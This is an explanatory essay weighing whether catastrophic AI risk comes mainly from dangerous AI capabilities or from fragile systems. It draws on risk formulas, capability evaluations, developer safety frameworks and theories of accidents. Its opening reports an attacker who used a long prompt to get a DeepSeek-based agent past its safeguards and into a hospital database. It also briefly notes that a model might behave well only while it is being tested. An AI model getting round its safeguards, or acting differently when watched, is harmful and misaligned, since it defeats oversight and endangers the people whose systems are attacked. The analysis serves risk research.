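# Dangerous AI capabilities or fragile systems: where catastrophic AI risk comes from

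## What is being asked, and can it have a single answer?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting breakdown of essential systems such as power, water or health care. Researchers and policymakers disagree about where most of that risk comes from. Some point to the AI systems themselves. As these get better at finding software flaws or guiding work on a pathogen, more people gain the means to do great harm, so this camp would first limit who gets those abilities. Others point to weaknesses in the software, institutions and public health services that an attack would hit, and would strengthen those first. Money and political attention are limited, so the disagreement affects what governments and companies do. It is also hard to state clearly, because many of the outcomes that worry both camps require both a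 powerful tool and a weak target.

An intrusion that became public in November 2026 involved both dangerous AI capabilities and fragile systems. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026), a Hindi-language news report, describes how an attacker spent more than two weeks breaking into a European telecommunications company's systems with the help of an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The attacker had built the agent on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and used a prompt of about 78,000 characters to get past the model's safeguards. Working from short instructions, the agent scanned the network, looked for weak points and changed its method when blocked. It eventually reached the database of a hospital information system.

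The attacker exploited ordinary weaknesses. One was a flaw in Cisco's BroadWorks software for which Cisco already had a fix, and another was a default password that nobody had changed on the hospital database. The security firm that uncovered the operation estimated that the attacker could reach hundreds of thousands of records, but no third party has checked that figure. It is also unclear how much data the attacker took.

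The attack needed both a capable attacker and a weak target. Installing the fix and changing the password would have closed both of those routes, though an agent that switches methods when blocked might have found another. Without the agent, a skilled person could have used the same flaw and password, but would have had to do two weeks of scanning and testing by hand. The AI supplied only part of the capability, since a human built the framework and gave the orders.

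Even on the firm's account, this was a data breach, far short of a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic scale. The hospital case is useful because its structure is the same at larger scales.

### The terms

A capability is something an AI system can do, and it is dangerous when it would materially help to cause severe harm. Many dangerous capabilities also have legitimate uses. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) covers an FBI advisory on ARTEX, a framework its developers built to test computer network defences. According to the FBI, ARTEX now lets attackers with limited technical expertise automate several stages of an intrusion, and some intrusions went from first targeting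 to privileged access in under three hours.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Chin counts an AI model's capability as the hazard because whether it leads to harm depends on who holds it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, reserve the word "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a weakness, such as a burglar. A flood has no intent, so it is only a hazard. An AI model sitting on a server is at most a hazard, and it becomes part of a threat when someone (or, on some views, the system itself) intends to do damage with it.

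Exposure is how many people, systems or assets the hazard can reach. The telecommunications company had 13 other organisations running on its systems, and the attacker went after those too, so one way in exposed all of them. Vulnerability is how easily whatever is exposed comes to harm, and an unchanged default password is a clear example. Programmers also use "vulnerability" for a flaw in code, which is better called a "software vulnerability", since a hospital can be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to code, such as having no practice in working without computers.

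Resilience is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. It overlaps with low vulnerability but is broader, because a hospital that is easy to break into may still recover quickly. Business Today's *No screens, no systems* describes an example from Romania in February 2024, when ransomware (software that scrambles files until the victim pays) infected 26 hospitals and officials disconnected more than 100 from the internet to stop it spreading. Staff switched to paper. Most hospitals had fairly recent backups, and most were close to normal within five days. There were no reported deaths or serious harm to patients, but some data was permanently lost.

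Other hospitals may not do as well. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) reports a survey of 284 people who buy security products for European hospitals. While 59% were confident that their hospital could run safely for 24 hours without its electronic health records, only 14% were confident that it could do so for 72 hours. Confidence is weaker evidence than performance, and about a third of respondents could not point to a full rehearsal that would have tested theirs.

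People disagree about whether most catastrophic AI risk comes from dangerous capabilities or from fragile systems. A system is fragile if a local failure spreads easily or is hard to recover from.

### Two formulas, and why nobody should multiply with them

Risk analysts have two standard ways of writing down how these things combine. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the one common for accidents and natural disasters:

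Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula notional and add that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". They use it to show that there is more than one place to intervene. The managers of a chemical plant can lower the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, lower exposure by building far from towns, or lower vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. A longer version of the formula divides the product by the ability to cope, so a society that recovers well faces less risk from the same hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, the ability to cope might be zero, in which case the risk would have no upper limit.

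Security agencies prefer a version that starts from an adversary:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank report on AI and global security, divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities, including AI tools that make an attacker more effective. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technology, institutions and oversight. Consequence is the harm that follows, including how far it spreads. Exposure is not a separate term, so the number of people within reach of the harm has to be counted under consequence.

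The report uses polio as an example of a risk that fell while the hazard remained. The virus still exists, but vaccination protected most of the people it could infect. The Federation of American Scientists considers AI awkward because it can affect all three terms of the formula at once, by making attackers more capable, adding complexity that hides weaknesses, and shortening the time available to respond. The federation also warns readers to treat the formula as a heuristic, not a literal equation.

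The US Department of Homeland Security multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence to rank terrorist risks to American infrastructure. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that this formula was unsound for the purpose. It ignores correlations among its terms, and its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. The risks it gives for separate targets cannot simply be added together, and a defender cannot use the scores to work out how best to divide a budget.

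The objection most relevant to AI is correlation. Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability gives the right answer only if weak targets are attacked no more often than strong ones, but attackers choose their targets. Suppose there are ten hospitals, one that any intruder can enter and nine that none can, and one attempted break-in a year. If the attacker picks a hospital at random, the expected number of successful break-ins is 0.1 a year, which equals one attempt multiplied by the average vulnerability of 10%. If the attacker checks all ten hospitals first and picks the weak one, the expected number is 1 a year, ten times higher, even though the averages are the same.

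Attackers who use AI can scan networks for weaknesses in minutes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Becker's Hospital Review's *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims*. This lets them attempt more attacks and aim them at the weakest targets. A better tool can therefore raise the risk by more than the threat term alone would show, and the extra risk is largest where there are a few very weak targets among many strong ones.

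Defenders who forget that attackers adapt can put their resources in the wrong place. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showed this with a hypothetical example. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker always chooses B, the defender should concentrate on B, because that saves 540,000 lives on average and split protection saves 480,000. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A the four times in ten that it won't. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but split protection now saves 576,000.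 The better policy changes even though both sides started with correct odds. In a reply to a critic, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) concluded that the formula should not be used at all.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was milder. Its committee agreed that a thinking adversary makes threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on one another, because hardening one target changes the odds of an attack on another. Analysts who ignore this will overrate a defence if attackers can move elsewhere and underrate it if it deters them. In the closing chapter, "The Path Forward", the committee kept the three terms for organising information but rejected multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk.

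That seems the right position for AI as well, and the point about moving elsewhere applies to both camps. An attacker can try another hospital if the first is patched, or another AI model if they lose access to one. IBTimes UK notes that ARTEX connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

### An invented example

Even if an analyst knew every relevant number, it would still be unclear which factor was "mainly" responsible. The invented figures below give the yearly chance of a catastrophe in four possible worlds.

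| | Robust system | Fragile system |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous AI capability** | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Dangerous AI capability** | 0.4% | 3% |

Suppose the world is in the bottom right-hand cell, with both problems and a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe. That is 2.9 percentage points above the safest cell. Removing the capability lowers the chance to 0.3%, a reduction of 2.7 points. Removing the fragility instead lowers it to 0.4%, a reduction of 2.6 points. An advocate of limiting capabilities can therefore claim 93% of the excess risk, and an advocate of repairing the system can claim 90%. Both calculations are correct, even though the two reductions add up to 5.3 points, well over the 2.9-point excess.

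The surplus comes from double counting. The capability alone adds only 0.3 points, and fragility alone adds only 0.2. The other 2.4 points exist only when both are present, so removing either one removes all 2.4, and both advocates count them.

The Shapley value, from the theory of games in which players earn a reward jointly, is a standard way to divide such a total so that the shares add up. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be removed. Removing the capability lowers the risk by 2.7 points if it is done first and by 0.3 if the fragility is already gone, so the capability's share is 1.5. The figures for fragility are 2.6 and 0.2, so its share is 1.4, and the two shares sum to 2.9. Because the method treats the two factors alike, it divides equally between them the 2.4 points that depend on both. The shares don't predict the effect of an actual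 policy, since removing the capability would lower the risk by either 2.7 or 0.3 points, depending on whether the fragility remained.

The overlap doesn't depend on the last cell being exactly 3%. Fragility alone triples the baseline risk and the capability alone quadruples it, so if the two effects multiplied, the last cell would be 1.2%. Removing the capability would then save 0.9 points and removing the fragility 0.8, which together still exceed the 1.1-point excess over the baseline. The overlap disappears only if the effects add, which would make the last cell 0.6%. Removing the capability would then save 0.3 points and removing the fragility 0.2, and the question would have a single answer. For misuse of AI, where an attack has to find a weak point, adding seems the least plausible of the three assumptions.

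Nobody can fill in the table for the real world. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available method for modelling AI risk. They also point out that simpler models still treat variables as independent when they are not.

Incidents provide limited evidence because most fall in the right-hand column, where systems are weak. The Romanian attack hit weak systems with no reported help from AI. So did the October 2026 attack that made the University of New Mexico's hospitals divert ambulances and cancel a day's clinic appointments, which Help Net Security describes in *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The telecommunications intrusion belongs in the cell that combines dangerous AI with weak systems. An AI-equipped attacker who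 fails against a well-defended hospital seldom makes the news, so the cell for dangerous AI and strong systems, which would show how dangerous the capability is by itself, stays nearly empty.

Hendrycks and Mazeika draw a lesson from safety engineering that applies here. Looking for a single root cause when a complex system fails leaves out much of what produced the failure, and asking how the various factors contributed is more fruitful.

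### Three things "mainly" can mean

Policymakers still have to choose where to start, so the question is worth keeping, but it should be more precise. People who say that catastrophic AI risk comes mainly from one source may be making any of three claims.

They may mean that removing this factor would lower the risk most. In the invented example, this is the comparison of 2.7 with 2.6. The two figures will tend to be close when both factors are necessary for most of the harm. The comparison also assumes that a factor can be removed completely, which is seldom possible. No one can fix every vulnerable hospital. IBTimes UK reports that GitHub took down the original ARTEX code in October 2026, but that copies remained available in other versions and archives.

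They may mean that this factor explains why the risk has risen recently. The answer then depends on which factor came first. If the invented world was already fragile when the capability arrived, the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.3% to 3%, and the capability accounts for the whole rise. If the capability came first and the system decayed later, the chance rose from 0.4% to 3%, and fragility accounts for the whole rise. Both histories end in the same cell, with the same remedies available.

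Arguments about particular incidents often confuse this meaning with the previous one. Amar Ujala concluded from the telecommunications case that old mistakes matter more than an attacker's new technology. That is sensible advice on what to fix, but it is misleading about what is new, because default passwords have been around for decades and agents have only recently been able to find them unaided. Old weaknesses and a new capability also combined in an attack that the security firm Sysdig called the first ransomware operation run by a language model. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, the operation relied on known, older software vulnerabilities, and the researchers were struck that a model had strung them together and, in one sequence, gone from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

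Or they may mean that this factor is the one people can reduce soonest and most cheaply. The Federation of American Scientists takes this approach when it recommends working on whichever of threat, vulnerability and consequence is most tractable in the case at hand. The answer then depends on costs and timing, which the table leaves out. Suppose that limits on the capability could start at once but would hold for only two years, and that repairing the fragile system would take five years and then last. If we add up the points saved each year over a decade, as a rough measure, the limits save 5.4 and the repairs 13. If the limits held for five years, they would save 13.5, slightly more than the repairs. Doing both would then save 26.5, because the limits would cover the five years before the repairs were finished.

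## Why might dangerous capabilities be the main source of risk?

Some people would like to kill thousands of strangers, but very few of them could do it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, note that even well-resourced terrorist groups trying to cause extreme harm often fail. People who have the skills, such as experienced virologists, rarely want to use them this way. An AI system that could stand in for an expert would make those skills available to people who do. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, worries that AI could take the place of a human adviser on chemical or biological weapons and greatly increase the number of people able to make and use them.

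AI could make a catastrophic attack much more likely by enabling more people to carry one out, even if nobody becomes more hostile and no target becomes weaker. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people want to carry out such an attack and 1 in 10,000 such people could succeed. The expected number of able attackers is 0.1, and the chance that there is at least one is just under 10%. If AI raises the share to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 10, and there is almost certainly at least one. Defenders would then have to stop 99 of every 100 able attackers to bring the expected number back to 0.1.

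The increase is this large only if AI supplies what would-be attackers lack. If most of them fail because they can't get the materials or keep a plot secret, better advice will barely raise the share who are able to succeed. That share also depends on existing defences. The figure of 1 in 100 would fall if hospitals fixed their software or vaccines arrived sooner, so the calculation assumes that fragility stays constant and doesn't show that it is unimportant.

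In another respect, the calculation may understate the danger, because it ignores attackers who could already succeed. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI can also raise the chance of success at each step of a cyberattack, let an attacker attempt more in the same time, and help coordinate the stages.

### The factor that is changing fastest

Capability also seems to be changing faster than anything else in the risk formulas. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Two years later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Hospitals and water companies rarely change as much in two years. However, the claim about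 Astra is OpenAI's own assessment and covers only cybersecurity.

AI capabilities may start to improve even faster. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US regulators it had met one of its own safety thresholds. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

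That would explain a recent rise in risk, but a factor that moves this quickly may also be the hardest to hold back.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

If dangerous capabilities are the main source of risk, developers need to know which models have them. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed that developers test for them during training and before release. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. Their list of nine capabilities includes cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

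Shevlane and colleagues separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and recommend testing both. But their rule of thumb treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because the worst case for intent is already assumed, the rating depends on capability.

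Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, shows how a test result can lead to action. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must either have safeguards Y in place or delay release or further development.

The argument begins with a threat model, an account of who would do the harm and how. In this one, a determined person without deep expertise uses an AI model for advice while making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

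The next step is to choose a proxy task, because the ideal experiment cannot be run. It would give one group of such people basic equipment and the model, give another group only the equipment, and compare how many in each succeeded, but the participants would be making and releasing real weapons. Researchers could instead have volunteers do laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless pathogen. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into questions for a model. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model biology or chemistry questions.

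The third part is a score. In a trial with two groups, the score is the uplift, the difference the model makes to people's success. In a question test, a low score is more informative than a high one. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to replace an expert, but a model that passes may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. As models improve and pass the easy tests, evaluators need slower and more expensive ones. But a low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. For example, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was many months old before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it much better.

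The fourth part is a threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Because the tests are rough, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when a model seems to be getting close to the threshold.

Under the last part, the safeguard, the developer may release the model only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting such advice, and must store its parameters where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do this should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about when the capability will arrive could accept this arrangement. Those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive would give up little beyond the cost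 of testing.

This procedure depends on someone thinking of the right threat. Shevlane and colleagues accept that evaluators will miss some routes to disaster, and that a model that can recognise a test might behave well only while it is being tested. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) object to selective testing of commonly cited hazards. They propose a more systematic search that starts from a system's specialist knowledge, the actions it can take and the parts of society it could affect, as well as its capabilities.

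### Developers' thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capabilities could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could introduce unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

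The safeguards vary by field. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, a High rating in biology or chemistry calls for security controls, plus protection against misuse if the model is released outside the company. A High rating in AI self-improvement calls only for security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ratings.

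OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the upper level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. In the meantime, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of another on hold. It also left many Astra and cyber research projects suspended until they could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI therefore accepted delays and extra computing on the basis of a suspicion. It was also rewriting the framework as its models were reaching the thresholds.

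Anthropic has moved away from the original if-then design, which tied each capability level to safeguards the company would need. Anthropic promised to pause if necessary to keep to it. Anthropic introduced the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports. According to the news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the reports are due every three to six months, and Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about measuring capability thresholds.

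Critics see the rewrite as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. GovAI is more forgiving because it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain commitments it wouldn't follow. But it thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

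Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. But if Calvin is right, crossing a threshold no longer requires the company to stop when its safeguards fall short.

By December 2026 OpenAI wanted all developers to share the same capability limits. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity tracks general ability, so it can't be used to distinguish a model that is good at biology from one that is good at hacking. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity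 values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Almost any limit on a dangerous capability also hinders legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They mention an image generator that refused to depict Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Where possible, they prefer measures that reduce the harm from misuse or punish the misuser afterwards, because these can take account of what someone did.

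They think capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI systems can do or who can use them, become more justified under three conditions:

- The potential harm from misuse is large.
- Measures at later stages would not be effective enough.
- Developers or governments can restrict the capability in a targeted way, with little effect on legitimate use.

Because of the condition about later measures, the argument for restriction depends partly on fragility. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep out of most hands because they are so hard to defend against. If society could easily block or absorb an AI-assisted attack, the argument for restricting the AI would be weaker.

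To weigh a measure, they multiply two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the percentage by which the measure cuts misuse divided by the percentage by which it cuts legitimate use. (One sentence in the paper inverts the second ratio, but the formula only works with misuse on top.) The product is the harm avoided divided by the benefit lost, so a measure is worth having if the product is above 1, leaving aside what the measure costs to run.

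Suppose a hypothetical model's legitimate uses are worth 100 units a year and its misuse does 20 units of harm. A filter that prevents 60% of the harm and 5% of the legitimate use is worthwhile, because it avoids 12 units of harm and loses 5 units of value, a ratio of 2.4. A near-total ban that prevents 90% of the harm and 80% of the legitimate use is not worthwhile, because it avoids 18 units of harm but loses 80 units of value, a ratio of about 0.2.

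If the misuse would do 2,000 units of harm, both measures pass easily. The filter has a higher ratio than the ban, 240 against 22.5, but the ban is now the better choice because its net gain is 1,720 units against the filter's 1,195. The ratio shows whether a measure is better than nothing. A policymaker who picked the measure with the highest ratio could choose one that is too weak when the stakes are catastrophic.

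One of Anderljung and Hazell's own cases shows how restricting access to an AI program can fail to prevent misuse. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that penalised toxic molecules and reversed the setting. Within hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so a determined person could build another. Anderljung and Hazell still favour controlled access to such programs, because fewer people would then be able to cause harm. But someone has to make and spread a toxin before it harms anyone, and they think controls outside AI probably matter more, such as having companies that make chemicals to order screen their customers' requests.

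### Capability as a source of risk, and what it adds

Jackson and colleagues turn the same point into a general objection, arguing that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A capability test doesn't measure the attacker's motive or the target's defences, so nobody can tell from a higher score alone how much more likely a catastrophe has become, or whether a given safeguard is proportionate to the danger.

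This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a threshold as a measurement of risk. It is less of a problem for the able-attacker argument, which already includes people with a motive. That argument needs evidence that the share of those people who could succeed has risen, and by how much.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask for that evidence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and define marginal risk as the risk such a model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes their method. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk and defences that exist without open models, and presents evidence of the risk the release would add. The analyst then considers how hard it would be to defend against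 that added risk and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. Assessing it would change the answer in the invented example if older AI models had already raised the share of able attackers to 1 in 200. There would then be 5 able attackers before the new model arrived and 10 afterwards, so the new model would have added 5 rather than 9.9.

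In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that automated searches for software flaws posed low marginal risk. That conclusion is hard to extend to a model with the abilities OpenAI attributes to Astra. They also wrote that the risk would change as models and defences did.

The comparison also depends heavily on the starting point. If ten releases in a row each raise the share of able attackers by 58%, each looks like a moderate step from the one before, and the first adds only about 0.06 of an able attacker. Together, they raise the share a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Measuring marginal risk against a fixed date as well as against the latest rival would reveal this cumulative increase.

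### Can developers wait for proof?

People who emphasise capabilities reply that by the time harm is visible, it may be too late to act. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that a developer cannot undo an open release even if severe harms begin to emerge. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open release is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can still restrict or withdraw access, so waiting for harm to become visible is less dangerous, provided nobody has stolen the model's parameters.

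Because catastrophes are rare, a few years without one is also weak evidence of safety. If a new capability raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, there would still be a 77% chance of five years without one, compared with 95% if the yearly chance had stayed at 1%. Observers could easily take those five years as evidence that the warnings were wrong.

Waiting also makes uplift harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will find it increasingly difficult to learn how attacks go without it. The historical record would no longer provide a baseline, and researchers might have to run trials with recruited participants to estimate uplift.

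Developers should still provide evidence of marginal risk, and they can gather it without waiting for harm by running trials with and without a model before release. The harder disagreement is over what to do when the results are unclear. In August 2026 OpenAI treated its inability to rule out a critical capability as a reason for caution. Waiting for a clearer signal works only if the developer notices it, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it had not always immediately noticed a significant acceleration in its own model development.

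## Why might fragile systems be the main source of risk?

People who argue that AI creates more able attackers treat the targets as fixed. Researchers who study accidents usually start with the system instead. They assume that something will go wrong sooner or later, and ask why some failures stay small while others spread.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut, misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Either the stuck valve or the misleading light alone would not necessarily have ruined the reactor.

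Perrow attributed this to two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see in time. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so each step follows quickly from the last and nobody can pause the process or swap in a substitute. A nuclear plant has both properties, unlike a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple, or a university, which is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow considered serious accidents "normal" in systems with both, meaning that the design makes them inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare. He also warned that safety devices add parts, which can interact with the rest of the system.

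If he is right, an attacker who wants to do great damage to such a system has to cause only the first failure.

### Small causes of very large disasters

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied similar thinking to disasters that would end humanity or permanently limit its prospects. They criticise researchers on such disasters for concentrating on hazards, such as asteroids or misaligned AI, and neglecting vulnerability and exposure. They cite histories of collapsed civilisations, in which a fairly small shock could bring down an already weak society. Harms can also build up slowly, without any single shock.

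Liu and colleagues classify vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being alive, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, as when the world relies on a few staple crops or on computer chips with the same security flaw. People create or keep the rest on purpose. Intelligence agencies hold back software flaws they hope to exploit, and nuclear states keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false.

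Better surveillance through AI would destroy nothing by itself, but it could reveal the location of nuclear forces that a government had believed were safe from attack. The danger would come from the way deterrence works, since a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early.

Liu and colleagues concede that some hazards would be so large that the state of society would hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable. They also concede that a vulnerability always needs a trigger, however minor. Their paper provides a classification but does not estimate how likely any of these collapses is.

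### A vulnerable world and a fragile one

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

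Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

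Both camps can use this argument, because the black ball is a dangerous capability but devastates only a world that can't restrain its use. Bostrom also compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a single small nuclear bomb, and the other produces a pathogen that could kill billions from one release. He thinks the pathogen would threaten civilisation but the bomb might not. Since the projects require about the same skill and effort, the difference in threat comes from how far the harm spreads.

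In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) adds a danger that does not require a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As beneficial and mixed technologies (white and grey balls) accumulate, each new one depends on earlier ones, and the whole system becomes easier to bring down. Manheim proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

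He gives the example of farming. A traditional family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour if something failed. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on distant servers. If a system needs all its parts, and they fail independently, its chance of failing is one minus the product of the parts' chances of surviving. If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a system with 10 parts has a 9.6% chance of failing that year, and a system with 100 parts has a 63% chance.

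Manheim doesn't expect companies to fix fragile systems on their own. A company can lose no more than its own existence, even if its failure harms many others, so it has too little reason to pay for reliability that mainly benefits everyone else. Moderate spending on reliability can even make matters worse, because rarer failures give people time to build more on a fragile system before it fails.

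Collapse requires more than weak parts, however. Manheim sets three conditions:

- People can't return to simpler systems, because they have scrapped the old equipment or lost the skills.
- Failures are rare enough for complexity to grow past the point where anyone could maintain or replace it.
- Failures spread from system to system, or many systems share a single point of failure.

He also assumes that weaknesses remain hard to find. AI may be making them easier to find, since researchers found more software vulnerabilities in 2026, but attackers can use the same tools.

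The hypotheses differ most over whether a catastrophe requires someone with bad intentions. Bostrom's imaginary bomb needs somebody willing to use it, so surveillance and policing could help. Manheim's collapse could start with a flood or a botched update, which policing would not prevent. Manheim thinks the risk is growing, but in discussing the farm example he calls it "likely not yet critical". His paper therefore supports a warning about where technology is heading more than a claim that fragility is already the main source of catastrophic risk.

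### How a local failure grows

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) illustrates the process with a simple example. A power station fails, and the computer servers it powers go down. Other power stations controlled by those servers then shut down, which cuts off more servers. The failure of one station eventually blacks out more than half the system.

Whether a blackout becomes a disaster depends on how quickly engineers can restore power. They can restart a power station quickly if they have electricity, working communications and spare parts. If the blackout has also cut off communications, repairs to one system have to wait for repairs to the other. Meanwhile, hospital batteries run down and water pumps stop, so a week-long outage does lasting harm where an hour-long one would have been a nuisance.

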